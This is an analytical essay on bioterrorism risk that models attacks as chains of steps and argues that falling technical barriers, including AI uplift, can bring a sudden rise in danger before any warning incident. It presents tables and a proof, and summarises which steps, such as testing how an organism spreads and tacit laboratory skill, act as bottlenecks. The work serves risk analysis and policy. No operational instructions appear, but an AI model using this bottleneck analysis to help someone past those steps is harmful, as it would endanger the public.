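# Falling technical barriers, false reassurance and the risk of a sudden rise in danger without warning

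## The argument and its premises

Some technologies can be used for both good and harm, and causing some of those harms requires a long series of difficult tasks. Progress makes the tasks easier, usually a few at a time. According to one argument, made most often in work on biological weapons, this pattern misleads people. The danger barely changes when the first tasks become easy, so people are reassured when nothing bad happens. When the last tasks become easy, the danger may rise steeply, possibly without a smaller disaster beforehand to warn people.

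A vault behind six doors illustrates the pattern. A thousand people try to rob it every year, and each door stops nine out of ten of those who reach it. Those who fail leave no trace. At that rate, one thief gets through every thousand years on average. If one door then rusts off its hinges each year, the average rises to one theft a century after the first year and one a decade after the second. A watchman who counts thefts therefore has about a nine in ten chance of counting none in the first three years. He should expect one theft in the fourth year, when three doors are left, ten in the fifth and a hundred in the sixth. His record of the first three years is accurate but nearly useless as a guide to the fifth, because he would have recorded the same zeros if the doors had stopped rusting.

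### Terms

*Dual-use technology* serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, notes that it is awkward to govern because anything a government does to limit the harm will probably also restrict the benefit.

A *step* is one task that an actor must complete before harm can follow. The *chain* is the full series of steps. *End-to-end success* means that one actor or group has completed every step. *Actor power* is the skill, money, equipment and organisation an actor can bring to the steps. A government laboratory has far more of it than an amateur working alone.

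*Uplift* is the increase in an actor's chance of success that a tool brings, compared with not having it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that show why the comparison matters. In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack with the help of AI chatbots, and were alarmed by the results. However, they had no internet-only group for comparison. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, later included such a group in a similar exercise with 45 participants. The teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

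An *incident* is a harmful event, or a failed attempt at one, that outsiders can observe. If thieves give up at the second door and tell nobody, there is no incident. A *warning shot* is an incident, much smaller than the feared catastrophe, that people see and understand while they still have time to act. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasizes understanding. Its example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew of Soviet scientific advances and had stayed complacent, yet within a year of the launch Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik hurt nobody, so it is not an incident as defined here, but it shows how an event can prompt institutions to act when forecasts had not.

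### The biological chain

The argument's chain model comes from Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), published in *Health Security*. The chain begins with an intention, which may be malicious or merely misguided or irresponsible. The intention becomes a biological idea, the idea becomes data that describe an organism, and the data become a living organism. The actor then grows, tests and releases the organism.

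Sandberg and Nelson built the model in *Who Should We Fear More* to determine whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with many resources pose the greater danger. They conclude that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of necessary steps falls. This result does not show whether people will be complacent about the risk or whether small incidents will precede large ones, so those questions need separate evidence.

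Other analysts divide the chain differently. Walsh has five stages (conceiving a plan, acquiring what it needs, producing the material, turning it into a weapon, and delivering it) and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also goes step by step, to find where governments could intervene. The argument assumes that every step is necessary, but it doesn't depend on whether there are five or six.

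### The five premises

1. Serious harm requires every step in the chain.
2. Technology removes or eases steps over time.
3. Early removals raise the risk less than later ones.
4. People judge the danger largely by the harm they have seen so far.
5. Smaller incidents need not come before large ones.

The premise that every step is necessary is probably the least disputed. Peppin and colleagues rely heavily on it, pointing out that information is usually an early stage and that no harm follows until somebody has made a dangerous organism and released it. This is partly why they concluded in 2024 that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. Sceptics and people who fear a sudden rise in danger can therefore accept the same premise but disagree about what it implies for later years. Walsh cautions, however, that chain models can oversimplify and that some kinds of misuse may skip steps.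 An actor who falls well short of a catastrophe may also still hurt people, which would be an incident.

People disagree more sharply over whether technology is removing steps. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, predicted that the tools of synthetic biology would end up as commercial kits, which amateurs could acquire more easily. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes him at length and treats the fear that amateur biology will equip terrorists as a "myth". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, grants that advances in the life sciences may gradually bring such weapons closer to terrorists' reach, but objects that technical progress alone is no reason to exaggerate the threat, because political and social factors shape it too. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation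 GovAI, Righetti (2025) names three technical barriers that currently make an epidemic attack by a lone individual very unlikely: knowing what to make, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning an operation that the authorities do not stop. He thinks future AI systems might lower any of them.

A technology can change the outcome by lowering barriers, even if it doesn't remove any step entirely. Walsh illustrates this with a calculation based on an experiment in which the AI company OpenAI set a hundred people five written tasks that roughly followed the chain. Half of them had a chatbot as well as the internet, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the halves. Walsh treated the experts' accuracy scores as chances of success and multiplied them across the five tasks in 10,000 simulated runs. The average result was 0.5 per cent without the chatbot and 1.7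 per cent with it, a difference that requires an improvement of only a little more than a quarter on each task. The calculation shows how gains that look negligible individually can more than triple the overall chance of success. It provides almost no evidence about real attacks, because the scores are for written plans and the differences between the groups may be partly chance.

Steps can also become harder. Walsh observes that export controls and the screening of synthetic DNA orders both lower an actor's chance of success at some step. The second premise is therefore that technology lowers the difficulty of the chain faster than defenders raise it.

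"Early" and "later" in the third premise refer to the order in which steps become easy, whatever their place in the chain. If release became trivial while everything before it stayed hard, that early removal would change little. The doors in the vault example are equally strong, but real chains may have a *bottleneck*, a step so much harder than the others that it largely decides the outcome. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes that the most dangerous kind of biological attack has a bottleneck at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. If he is right, the risk stays low however many of the other steps become easy.

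The fourth premise is that people tend to judge the threat by past attacks. In March 2000, *The Bioterrorism Threat*, an abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, observed that the perceived threat of bioterrorism was far worse than anything experienced to date, and called that perception largely technologically driven. Eighteen months later, somebody posted lethal letters to American politicians and news organisations. When organisers of a Swiss project later asked life scientists about misuse, most rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that one point raised was that the tools had been around for years and only one large misuse of research had occurred, the letters of 2001.

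The rarity of past attacks is evidence about future risk, but people disagree about what it shows. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that plenty of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, the record will become a poor guide to future risk as technical barriers fall. If attacks have been rare because few people want to carry them out, the record is a much better guide, since easier access to the tools would leave the number of attacks mostly unchanged.

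The fifth premise is deliberately weak, claiming only that smaller incidents *need not* come first. Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how likely that is. He estimates that an attempt of the kind he studies has about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic (his range is 10 to 40 per cent). Four attempts in five would not, and some of those might serve as warnings if anybody noticed them. But if the attempts are independent, there is still a one in five chance that the first causes an epidemic. That chance is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the catastrophe *will* come without warning.

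### What follows, and three claims to keep apart

The first four premises together imply that harm stays rare as long as one hard step remains, even as the other steps become easy, because few actors can complete them all. People see that harm is rare and conclude that the danger is small and will stay small. This is *false reassurance*, meaning confidence based on evidence that would look much the same if the danger were close. These people may be right about the present. A watchman who reports that the risk of theft is tiny in the vault's first years is correct, but he is wrong to apply that estimate to later years, when fewer doors remain.

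If the fifth premise also holds, removing the last barriers could raise the risk sharply, and the first event anyone sees could be a large one. Because the argument rests on a "need not", it shows only that this outcome is possible. To establish that it is probable, someone would have to show that smaller incidents are unlikely, or that people would miss them or fail to act on them in time.

People often treat three claims as one: that the risk is rising, that the rise speeds up over time, and that it will go unnoticed. Each can be true without the others, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

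Only evidence about what actors can do and what they want can settle whether the risk is rising. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus without being caught or stopped, and that the number would be about 981,000 if AI systems provided good coaching in laboratory work and operational planning. The second figure depends on a hypothetical future system, and both estimates have wide ranges (23,000 to 405,000 for the present figure).

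The claim that risk rises faster late than early is about the shape of the curve. It follows almost arithmetically from the chain model, and it holds even for a technology that has stopped improving, because the curve still has a steep part, though nobody is approaching it.

There is already some evidence against the premise that the rise will go unnoticed. Several AI companies test their models for dangerous biological capabilities, and Righetti reports that by 2025 some had publicly warned that their models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Noticing the danger may not lead enough people to act, however. Sputnik suggests that a society can know the relevant facts for years without acting on them. People could also notice a steep rise as it happened if failed attempts were frequent and public.

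### Three meanings of "jump"

Writers who fear a sudden rise often speak of a jump in risk, and the word covers at least three different things.

A sudden rise may mean a true discontinuity, in which the risk jumps to a much higher level from one day to the next. This could happen if a company released a tool that carries out the only step most actors could not manage. An analyst who extends last year's trend will miss the jump, and only someone who tests the tool before its release has a chance of catching it.

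A sudden rise may also mean growth that is fast but smooth. If the vault's doors wore thin gradually instead of falling off, the expected number of thefts could still grow tenfold every year, yet no single day would differ much from the day before. This growth would look like a leap to a watchman who checks once every five years, but not to one who measures the doors every month.

It is also possible that the risk has not changed suddenly, and that only what people observe has. Righetti, for example, puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent today and at about 1.0 per cent with the AI coaching described above. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. At either of his rates, a decade would probably pass without such an epidemic (roughly a 98 per cent chance at the lower rate and 90 per cent at the higher), so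 the risk could rise sevenfold without any epidemic to reveal it. If the risk then stayed at 1.0 per cent for years before an epidemic finally came, newspapers would report a new era of danger, even though the danger had been the same the year before.

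## Why later reductions count for more

The premise that removing a barrier early raises the risk less than removing one later can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that a late removal adds more expected attacks, which follows from multiplication alone. The strong reading is that a late removal also multiplies the number of attacks by a larger factor, which is true only if the people who attempt the chain differ in ability.

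### Equal steps and equal actors

Suppose a chain has N steps, every actor passes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, so passing one doesn't change an actor's chance of passing the others. The chance of end-to-end success is then p^N. The vault with six doors was such a chain, with p = 0.1.

| Steps left | Chance of end-to-end success | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
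| 6 | 0.000001 | |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Reducing the chain from two steps to one accounts for about 90 per cent of the whole increase, while reducing it from six to five accounts for less than 0.01 per cent. Both reductions multiply the chance by ten, because removing a step always multiplies it by 1/p, however many steps remain. Similarly, a savings account at a fixed interest rate earns most of its money in its last years.

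There is therefore no jump on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications take up equal space. The logarithm of p^N is N times the logarithm of p, so the graph is a straight line. An analyst who somehow knew the chance at six steps and at five could forecast the chance at one step exactly. Absolute numbers matter when deciding how much to spend on prevention, since ten attacks do more damage than one, but the growth factor matters more to forecasters because most of them extend a growth rate, which works in this simple chain.

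The pattern in absolute increases also depends on the steps being hard. If p is 0.5, each removal only doubles the chance of success, and the last removal accounts for about half of the total increase. If p is 0.9, an actor already has a 53 per cent chance of finishing six steps, and removing five of them raises it only to 90 per cent. The first removal adds about 6 percentage points and the last adds 9, so the rise is almost even. Very capable actors therefore gain little from any removal, which matters a great deal when there are weaker actors too.

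Technology usually makes a step easier without removing it. If a tool raises the chance of passing one step from p to q, it multiplies the chance of end-to-end success by q/p. Removing the step makes q equal to 1, which multiplies the chance of success by 1/p. On a log scale, making a step easier is therefore worth log(q/p) divided by log(1/p) of a removal. If p is 0.1, doubling it is worth 0.3 of a removal.

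*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on this idea to assess ESM3, an AI model that biologists use to design proteins. It divides the chain into seven steps and judges that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. The paper argues that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain, and credits Sandberg and Nelson with showing this mathematically. It makes this argument in response to some critics who hold that a biological AI tool adds to real-world risk only if it can affect the chain on its own.

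The arithmetic supports the reply. If an actor has a 0.1 probability of passing each of seven steps and a tool doubles that probability for four of them, the chance of end-to-end success rises sixteenfold. That is equivalent to removing 1.2 steps, although all seven remain. But if the tool raised the probability for those four steps by only a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11, the chance of end-to-end success would rise by just 46 per cent, equivalent to removing about a sixth of a step. The paper's judgement that ESM3 could ease four steps is subjective, as it acknowledges, and we can't tell from the number of eased steps alone whether the chance of success would rise sixteenfold or by less than half.

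Righetti estimates that good AI coaching would raise the risk sevenfold. In a chain where p is 0.1, that is equivalent to removing roughly four-fifths of one step, far less than the five steps removed in the table.

The number of steps, N, also has no fixed meaning. Walsh's chain has five stages and the ESM3 paper's has seven, although both describe much the same process. A single task that one actor in a hundred can pass is as hard as two tasks that each have a pass rate of one in ten, so an analyst can change N by dividing the tasks differently. When the formula treats the steps as equal, N is best understood as a measure of total difficulty and only loosely as a count of tasks.

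### Sandberg and Nelson's model

Everyone in the calculation so far has the same ability. Sandberg and Nelson allow it to vary. In their model, each actor has some amount of power, x, and the actor's chance of passing a step is

0.5 + 0.5 tanh(g(x − x0)).

Here x0 is the difficulty of the step, and g determines how sharply success depends on power. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1, so the whole formula rises from 0 to 1. Its graph is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

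If g is 1, an actor whose power is two units below the difficulty passes the step about 1.8 per cent of the time. The figure rises to about 12 per cent at one unit below, 50 per cent when power equals difficulty, 88 per cent at one unit above and 98 per cent at two units above. A well-equipped state laboratory near the top of the curve would therefore gain almost nothing from more money or staff, while an actor near the middle would gain a lot. Raising g makes the curve steeper. If g is 2, an actor one unit below the difficulty passes only about 1.8 per cent of the time, and at very high values of g, passing depends almost entirely on whether the actor's power exceeds the difficulty.

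An actor's chance of finishing N equal steps is its chance of passing one step, raised to the power N, so a long chain magnifies differences between actors. With g again at 1, an actor one unit above the difficulty is about seven times as likely to pass a single step as an actor one unit below it. Over six steps, the stronger actor is about 163,000 times as likely to succeed, finishing 47 times in a hundred attempts compared with about three times in a million for the weaker one.

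In their model, Sandberg and Nelson also assume that the number of actors at each level of power follows a *power law*, which means that it falls by a fixed factor every time power rises by a fixed factor. (The "power" in the name refers to an exponent, not to the actors' power.) Suppose ten times as much power always meant a hundred times fewer actors. If a million actors had at least one unit of power, 10,000 of them would have at least ten units and 100 would have at least a hundred. Human height doesn't follow a power law, because most adults are close to the average and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

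A power law is a reasonable first guess for how actor power is distributed, since money and organisation are both part of that power. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* lists income, wealth and the sizes of firms and cities among the well-established examples. However, *Top Wealth Is Distributed Weibull, Not Pareto*, by Teulings and Toussaint, strongly rejects the usual power law, the Pareto distribution, for the Forbes list of billionaires, and also rejects it for American cities and firms. A truncated Weibull distribution fitted better, and its upper tail thins out faster, so it implies fewer extremely large values. This is a discussion paper, so its findings are provisional. Neither work concerns people who might attempt an attack, and power among them could be distributed quite differently from wealth among billionaires.

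The formulas show fairly clearly why Sandberg and Nelson expect a powerful perpetrator, and why weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators as steps disappear. Under a power law, the number of actors rises at a moderate rate as power decreases. On the lower part of the sigmoid, an actor's chance of passing a step falls exponentially as power decreases, and a chain of N steps compounds that fall N times. Weak actors' greater numbers therefore can't make up for their poor chances in a long chain, but they often can in a short one.

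Montague summarises the same paper differently, as claiming that weak actors, as a class, account for most of the danger. The abstract supports this only for short chains. The two accounts are consistent if technology has already removed enough steps for weak actors to pose more danger in total than strong ones, but whether it has depends on the state of biotechnology and can't be determined from the model.

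### A worked example with three groups

An invented population shows how the overtaking happens. The numbers below are not from Sandberg and Nelson, and three groups stand in for their continuous range of actors:

- 1,000,000 weak actors, who pass each step with probability 0.05
- 1,000 middling actors, who pass each step with probability 0.3
- 10 strong actors, who pass each step with probability 0.9

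On the sigmoid with g = 1, these correspond to actors about 1.5 units below the difficulty, 0.4 units below it and 1.1 units above it.

Each actor attempts the chain once. If a group has n actors and each passes a step with probability s, its expected number of successes on a chain of N steps is n × s^N. For the weak group at six steps, this is 1,000,000 × 0.05^6, or about 0.016. The percentages in the table are each group's share of all expected successes at that chain length.

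| Steps | Weak | Middling | Strong | Total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.016 (0.3%) | 0.73 (12.0%) | 5.3 (87.7%) | 6.1 | |
| 5 | 0.31 (3.6%) | 2.4 (28.1%) | 5.9 (68.3%) | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 (29.9%) | 8.1 (38.7%) | 6.6 (31.4%) | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 125 (78.5%) | 27 (17.0%) | 7.3 (4.6%) | 159 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 2,500 (96.2%) | 90 (3.5%) | 8.1 (0.3%) | 2,598 | 16 |
| 1 | 50,000 (99.4%) | 300 (0.6%) | 9 (0.02%) | 50,309 | 19 |

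At six steps, ten strong actors account for 88 per cent of the expected successes, although more than a million other people are trying. At four steps, the groups contribute almost equally, with the middling actors slightly ahead. At three steps, weak actors account for nearly four-fifths of the total, and at one step, strong actors contribute very little.

The weak can expect more successes than the strong once the number of steps, N, falls below log(100,000) / log(18), or 3.98, because the weak are 100,000 times as numerous and the strong are 18 times as likely to pass each step. If there were ten million weak actors instead of one million, the threshold would be 4.8 steps. If there were still a million but each passed a step only one time in a hundred, it would be 2.6. In this example, a fivefold change in ability moves the threshold further than a tenfold change in numbers.

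In the chain with equal actors, every removal multiplied the risk by the same factor. Here, successive removals multiply it by 1.4, 2.4, 7.6, 16 and 19. Each removal multiplies the successes of strong actors by 1.1, those of middling actors by 3.3 and those of weak actors by 20. At six steps, most successes come from strong actors, so removing a step raises the total relatively little. As weak actors come to account for most successes, the total grows at nearly their rate of twentyfold per step, which it can't exceed because no group grows faster.

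Following everyone through a single chain of six steps shows the same thing. The first step stops 95 per cent of those who attempt it, and the second and third stop nearly as large a share of those who reach them. The fourth stops 87 per cent, the fifth 59 per cent and the sixth only 30 per cent. All six steps are equally hard for a given actor, but the later ones stop a smaller share because the people who reach them are much more capable. On average, fewer than nine people reach the sixth step, and about six of them are strong. Removing that step lets only a few more people through, and because the steps are equally hard, removing any other would have exactly the same effect on the total.

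This growth bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who extended the trend would underestimate the total. In the model, there are 50,309 successes at one step. Someone who saw the total grow by a factor of 1.4 between six steps and five, and assumed the same factor for each later removal, would expect about 36. Someone who waited until the chain reached four steps and then extended the more recent factor of 2.4 would expect about 300.

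The best defence depends on the likely perpetrator. With six steps, a government that could watch ten strong actors closely would cover most of the danger, but with three steps it would cover less than 5 per cent. Montague favours intelligence work to detect large development programmes and plays down controls on who can use biotechnology. That makes sense if the chain is still long or has a very hard step. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* stresses that weak actors are diffuse and calls for regulation that acts in advance and adapts, which makes more sense if the chain is short. At least part of this policy disagreement is about how much difficulty remains.

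The growth factors also apply in reverse, when steps are added. Adding a sixth step to a chain of five cuts the expected successes by about 30 per cent, while adding a second step to a chain of one cuts them by about 95 per cent. A new safeguard therefore helps most when few obstacles are left, provided it stops weak actors as often as the old ones did. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that the steps must be sufficiently difficult and hard to bypass.

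The totals mean very little. Six successes from a chain of six steps is far above anything in the historical record, because far fewer than a million people attempt such an attack. If only one in 10,000 of each group tried, every total would be 10,000 times smaller, running from about 0.0006 to 5.0, but the shares and growth factors would be unchanged. The chance of at least one success doesn't always grow by the same factors, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. With so few people trying, and assuming that their attempts are independent, it would rise about fourfold, from 23 per cent at two steps to 99 per cent at one, while the expected number of successes would grow nineteenfold. The chance of at least one success accelerates in the same way as the expected number only while that chance is small.

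### Why the growth factor never falls

The rising growth factors do not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Suppose there are any number of groups, and that group i has nᵢ actors who each pass a step with probability sᵢ. Let F(N) be the total expected successes with N steps, which is the sum of all the terms nᵢ × sᵢ^N. The claim is that removing a step from a chain of N steps multiplies the total by at least as much as removing one from a chain of N + 1 steps:

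F(N − 1) / F(N) ≥ F(N) / F(N + 1).

Multiplying both sides by F(N) and F(N + 1) gives an equivalent statement that is easier to check:

F(N − 1) × F(N + 1) ≥ F(N)².

Mathematicians call a function with this property *log-convex*, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never bends downwards.

With only two groups, the left side minus the right side comes to

n₁ × n₂ × (s₁ × s₂)^(N − 1) × (s₁ − s₂)².

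This expression comes from writing out both products. The terms that involve only one group are the same on both sides and cancel. The terms that mix the groups leave the other factors multiplied by s₁² + s₂² − 2 × s₁ × s₂, which is the square of the difference between s₁ and s₂. The numbers of actors, their chances of success and the square can't be negative, so the expression is zero or more, which proves the claim for two groups.

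With three or more groups, each pair of groups contributes one expression of this form. None of these expressions is negative, so their sum isn't either, and the claim holds in general. The example passes the test when N is 5, because the total at four steps times the total at six is about 127, while the square of the total at five steps is about 75.

The expression equals zero only if s₁ and s₂ are the same, or if one of the groups is empty or has no chance of success. This is why equal actors gave a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Any difference in ability between actors who have some chance of success bends the line upwards. The bend may be slight, however, and the proof does not show when it will become steep.

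The proof also works for a continuous range of abilities, with an integral in place of the sum, so the acceleration depends on neither the sigmoid nor the power law. If Teulings and Toussaint are right that the usual power law overstates the number of giants, weak actors would overtake at a different point and the growth factor would rise at a different rate, but it still couldn't fall as equal steps disappear. The ESM3 paper presents the power law as an assumption behind the claim that easing steps raises the chance of success. That claim needs even fewer assumptions than the acceleration does, because a product of positive numbers always grows when one of them does.

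### The assumptions that matter

Everything above assumes that an actor has to complete every step and that, for an actor of a given ability, success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If some actors can skip a step, multiplying the chances for all the steps understates their overall chance of success. Repeated attempts and shared causes of failure would also change the numbers.

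The number of actors in each group should include only those who would attempt an attack, and some of the most capable actors may not want to. If the ten strong actors in the example never try, the growth factors become 3.7, 5.2, 11, 17 and 19. They still rise, but the early removals now increase the risk by a larger factor than before. The original table starts nearly flat because strong actors were already succeeding about five times, which hid the growth among everyone else. If only weak actors try, every removal multiplies the risk by 20, so the growth factor stays constant, though most of the absolute increase still comes at the end.

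The proof also assumes that the number of people who try stays constant. In practice, an easier task might attract more people, making the total rise by more than the table implies. Publicity about the danger might also lead governments to deter or arrest more of them, making the total rise by less.

This calculation assumes that removing a step helps everyone. Some technologies mostly help people who are already capable, perhaps because the equipment is expensive or takes years of training to use. If five of the six steps vanished for only the ten strong actors, the total would rise from 6.1 to about 9.7, compared with 50,309 if they vanished for everyone. This assumption is probably the first to check when a new tool appears, because an evaluation that finds a large benefit to experts doesn't show whether amateurs would benefit as much.

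Making steps easier has a somewhat different effect from removing them. Suppose technology lowers the difficulty of all six steps by half a unit at a time, on the sigmoid with g at 1. Total expected successes then grow by factors of about 6, 19, 28, 9 and 3. Growth accelerates at first, as weak actors overtake stronger ones in total successes. It slows once weak actors start to pass most steps, because an actor who usually succeeds has little left to gain. Under gradual easing, later reductions therefore produce larger proportional increases only until weak actors begin to succeed regularly. By then, in this example, expected successes have risen from 6 to nearly 19,000.

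Finally, both the table and the proof treat the steps as equally hard for any given actor. Without that assumption, the effect of a removal depends on which step disappears, and the growth factor can fall as well as rise. For example, if an easy step disappears after a hard one, the later removal matters less. Montague reports that Sandberg and Nelson recognised a related weakness in their analysis, because a single step much harder than the rest might invalidate their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat.

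## Steps of unequal difficulty

Suppose an actor passes each of five steps nine times in ten, but passes a sixth only once in a thousand attempts. The chance of passing all six is 0.9^5 × 0.001, or about 0.06 per cent. Removing all five easy steps raises that chance to 0.1 per cent, 1.7 times as high, while removing only the hard step raises it to 59 per cent, a thousand times as high.

The order in which the steps are removed therefore determines when the danger rises. The table shows the same six removals for one actor, with the hard step removed last, third or first.

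| Steps removed | Hard step goes last | Hard step goes third | Hard step goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059% | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| 1 | 0.066% | 0.066% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.073% | 0.073% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.081% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.090% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In each column, the risk jumps once, when the hard step is removed. The premise that early removals matter less than later ones holds if the hard step is removed last. If it is removed first, that removal multiplies the risk by a thousand, and the other five together multiply it by 1.7.

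People usually automate the easy steps first, which is some reason to expect a late jump in danger. But researchers also spend heavily on removing whatever holds up useful work. If the same step holds up both legitimate biologists and attackers, that barrier could fall early.

The number of steps remaining is a poor guide in either case. On a logarithmic scale, the hard step makes up 93 per cent of this chain's total difficulty, so an actor with only that step left still has nearly all of the difficulty ahead. A tool that raised the chance of passing it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would increase the risk tenfold, far more than removing the other five steps would. Sandberg and Nelson similarly concluded from their model that when steps are unequal, the most difficult one is the main limit on actors.

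The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same multiplication in 1993. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this theory, making a product takes many tasks, and poor work on any one lowers the value of the whole product. If ten workers each preserve 95 per cent of the product's value, 60 per cent remains. If one of the ten preserves only half, 32 per cent remains, however many extra people the firm hires for the other tasks.

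In such a process, improving one task helps more when the others already go well. Removing the hard step from the chain above raises the chance of success by 59 percentage points if the easy steps are still there, and by 99.9 points if they have already been removed. Removing the easy steps first may seem to do nothing, but it makes the later jump larger, though by less than a factor of two in this example.

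Kremer also showed that firms gain by putting their best workers together. For example, a product might require two tasks, and a firm might have two workers who each preserve 90 per cent of its value and two who each preserve 50 per cent. Pairs matched by ability produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total, while mixed pairs produce 0.90 in total. If capable attackers also seek each other out, groups will differ in power by more than their members differ in skill. A talented attacker who works alone and is bad at one necessary task will be much weaker than you would expect from his talents.

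### Testing as the bottleneck

Montague thinks the bottleneck for the most dangerous kind of biological attack is finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread outside the laboratory. His argument is theoretical and covers only catastrophes caused by something that spreads by itself and is new to those defending against it.

He reasons that spread depends much more on the surroundings than on the organism, and attributes 99 per cent or more of it to the surroundings. A developer therefore can't calculate from the design how an organism will spread, and has to test it. Laboratories are bad places for such tests because scientists build them to keep out the influences that matter. Any change to the design may also alter how the organism spreads, so the developer has to test again after each one. These rounds can't run side by side because each depends on the results of the last.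 Testing outdoors risks discovery, since the authorities can also see any effect that the developer can easily see.

Montague concludes that accidents and poorly funded individuals can't produce such an organism. Governments could, but they mostly have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations large enough to pay for the tests but small enough to escape notice. He doesn't expect AI to change this, because the developer lacks real-world data, which intelligence can't replace.

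Montague agrees with Sandberg and Nelson on this point more than his summary of their paper suggests, because they also expect a powerful perpetrator as long as many steps remain.

Whether the bottleneck makes weak actors harmless depends on how small their chance of passing it is. Suppose there are a million weak actors and ten strong ones, and each strong actor passes the bottleneck once in a hundred attempts. If every other step disappears and everyone tries once, the strong actors can expect 0.1 successes in total. The weak actors can expect fewer only if each has less than a one in ten million chance of passing it.

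Montague describes the testing as tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, but gives no calculation for either figure. Suppose weak actors pass an ordinary step one time in twenty, and "harder" means proportionally less likely to pass. A million weak actors can then expect five successes if testing is ten thousand times harder, but only 0.005 if it is ten million times harder. In this example, the two ends of his range lead to opposite conclusions about whether weak actors are dangerous.

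The argument is stronger if weak actors can't afford testing, because their chance of success is then zero however many of them try. If people could succeed by luck without testing, the argument would be weaker. Montague expects nearly everyone who skips the tests to fail because most altered organisms do badly in the wild, though he allows that agriculture may be an exception to his model. An organism already known to spread needs no such test, but he thinks defenders would cope much better with a disease they already understood.

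### The debate over tacit knowledge

Other researchers think the difficulty lies in practical skill. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris of King's College London argued that policy debates focus on access to materials and data and overlook *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily pass on in writing.

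Some of this knowledge could go into a manual, but nobody has written it down. Some is physical, like a cyclist's sense of balance, and each person has to learn it by doing. Some belongs to teams and develops as specialists from different fields work together. A better manual helps only with the first kind, and someone working alone can't acquire the third.

Much of the evidence that Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris present comes from researchers who observed student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer biological systems. One student had hoped to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other teams saw them repeat many cycles of failed experiments, and found that a standard part that worked in one laboratory often didn't work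 in another. Teams like these usually had guidance from experienced scientists, which most would-be attackers would lack.

Jefferson and her co-authors also reject the idea that standard parts make skill unnecessary. Engineers build aircraft from well-understood parts, yet members of the public can't build an airliner. Making one task systematic may even create a need for new skills elsewhere.

This evidence shows that skill was a real obstacle for beginners, but some of it dates from 2009, and it can't show how quickly the obstacle is shrinking. Its authors used "myth" to mean a widespread and misleading assumption that might still contain some truth, and they did not claim that there was no threat. They also quoted the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 had called synthetic biology "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

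*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that efforts to remove the need for tacit knowledge have broadly succeeded. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that scientists increasingly write detailed protocols so that readers can manage without such knowledge. He reports that other laboratories typically reproduce a cutting-edge advance after one year, undergraduates after five, and secondary-school students after 12 or 13.

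Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates already have the laboratory skills that worry him. American universities awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years, and he assumes that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields have similar skills. That makes 10,000 people, which he triples because the United States trains about a third of the world's scientists in these fields. The estimate is based on qualifications, so it doesn't show how many of these people could succeed alone or would want to.

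He forecast that within a decade, by about 2032, tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access to the information needed to start a new pandemic by themselves. He did not think they could do so in 2022, because nobody had publicly identified an organism credibly capable of it. He feared that well-meaning researchers would find one and publish the details.

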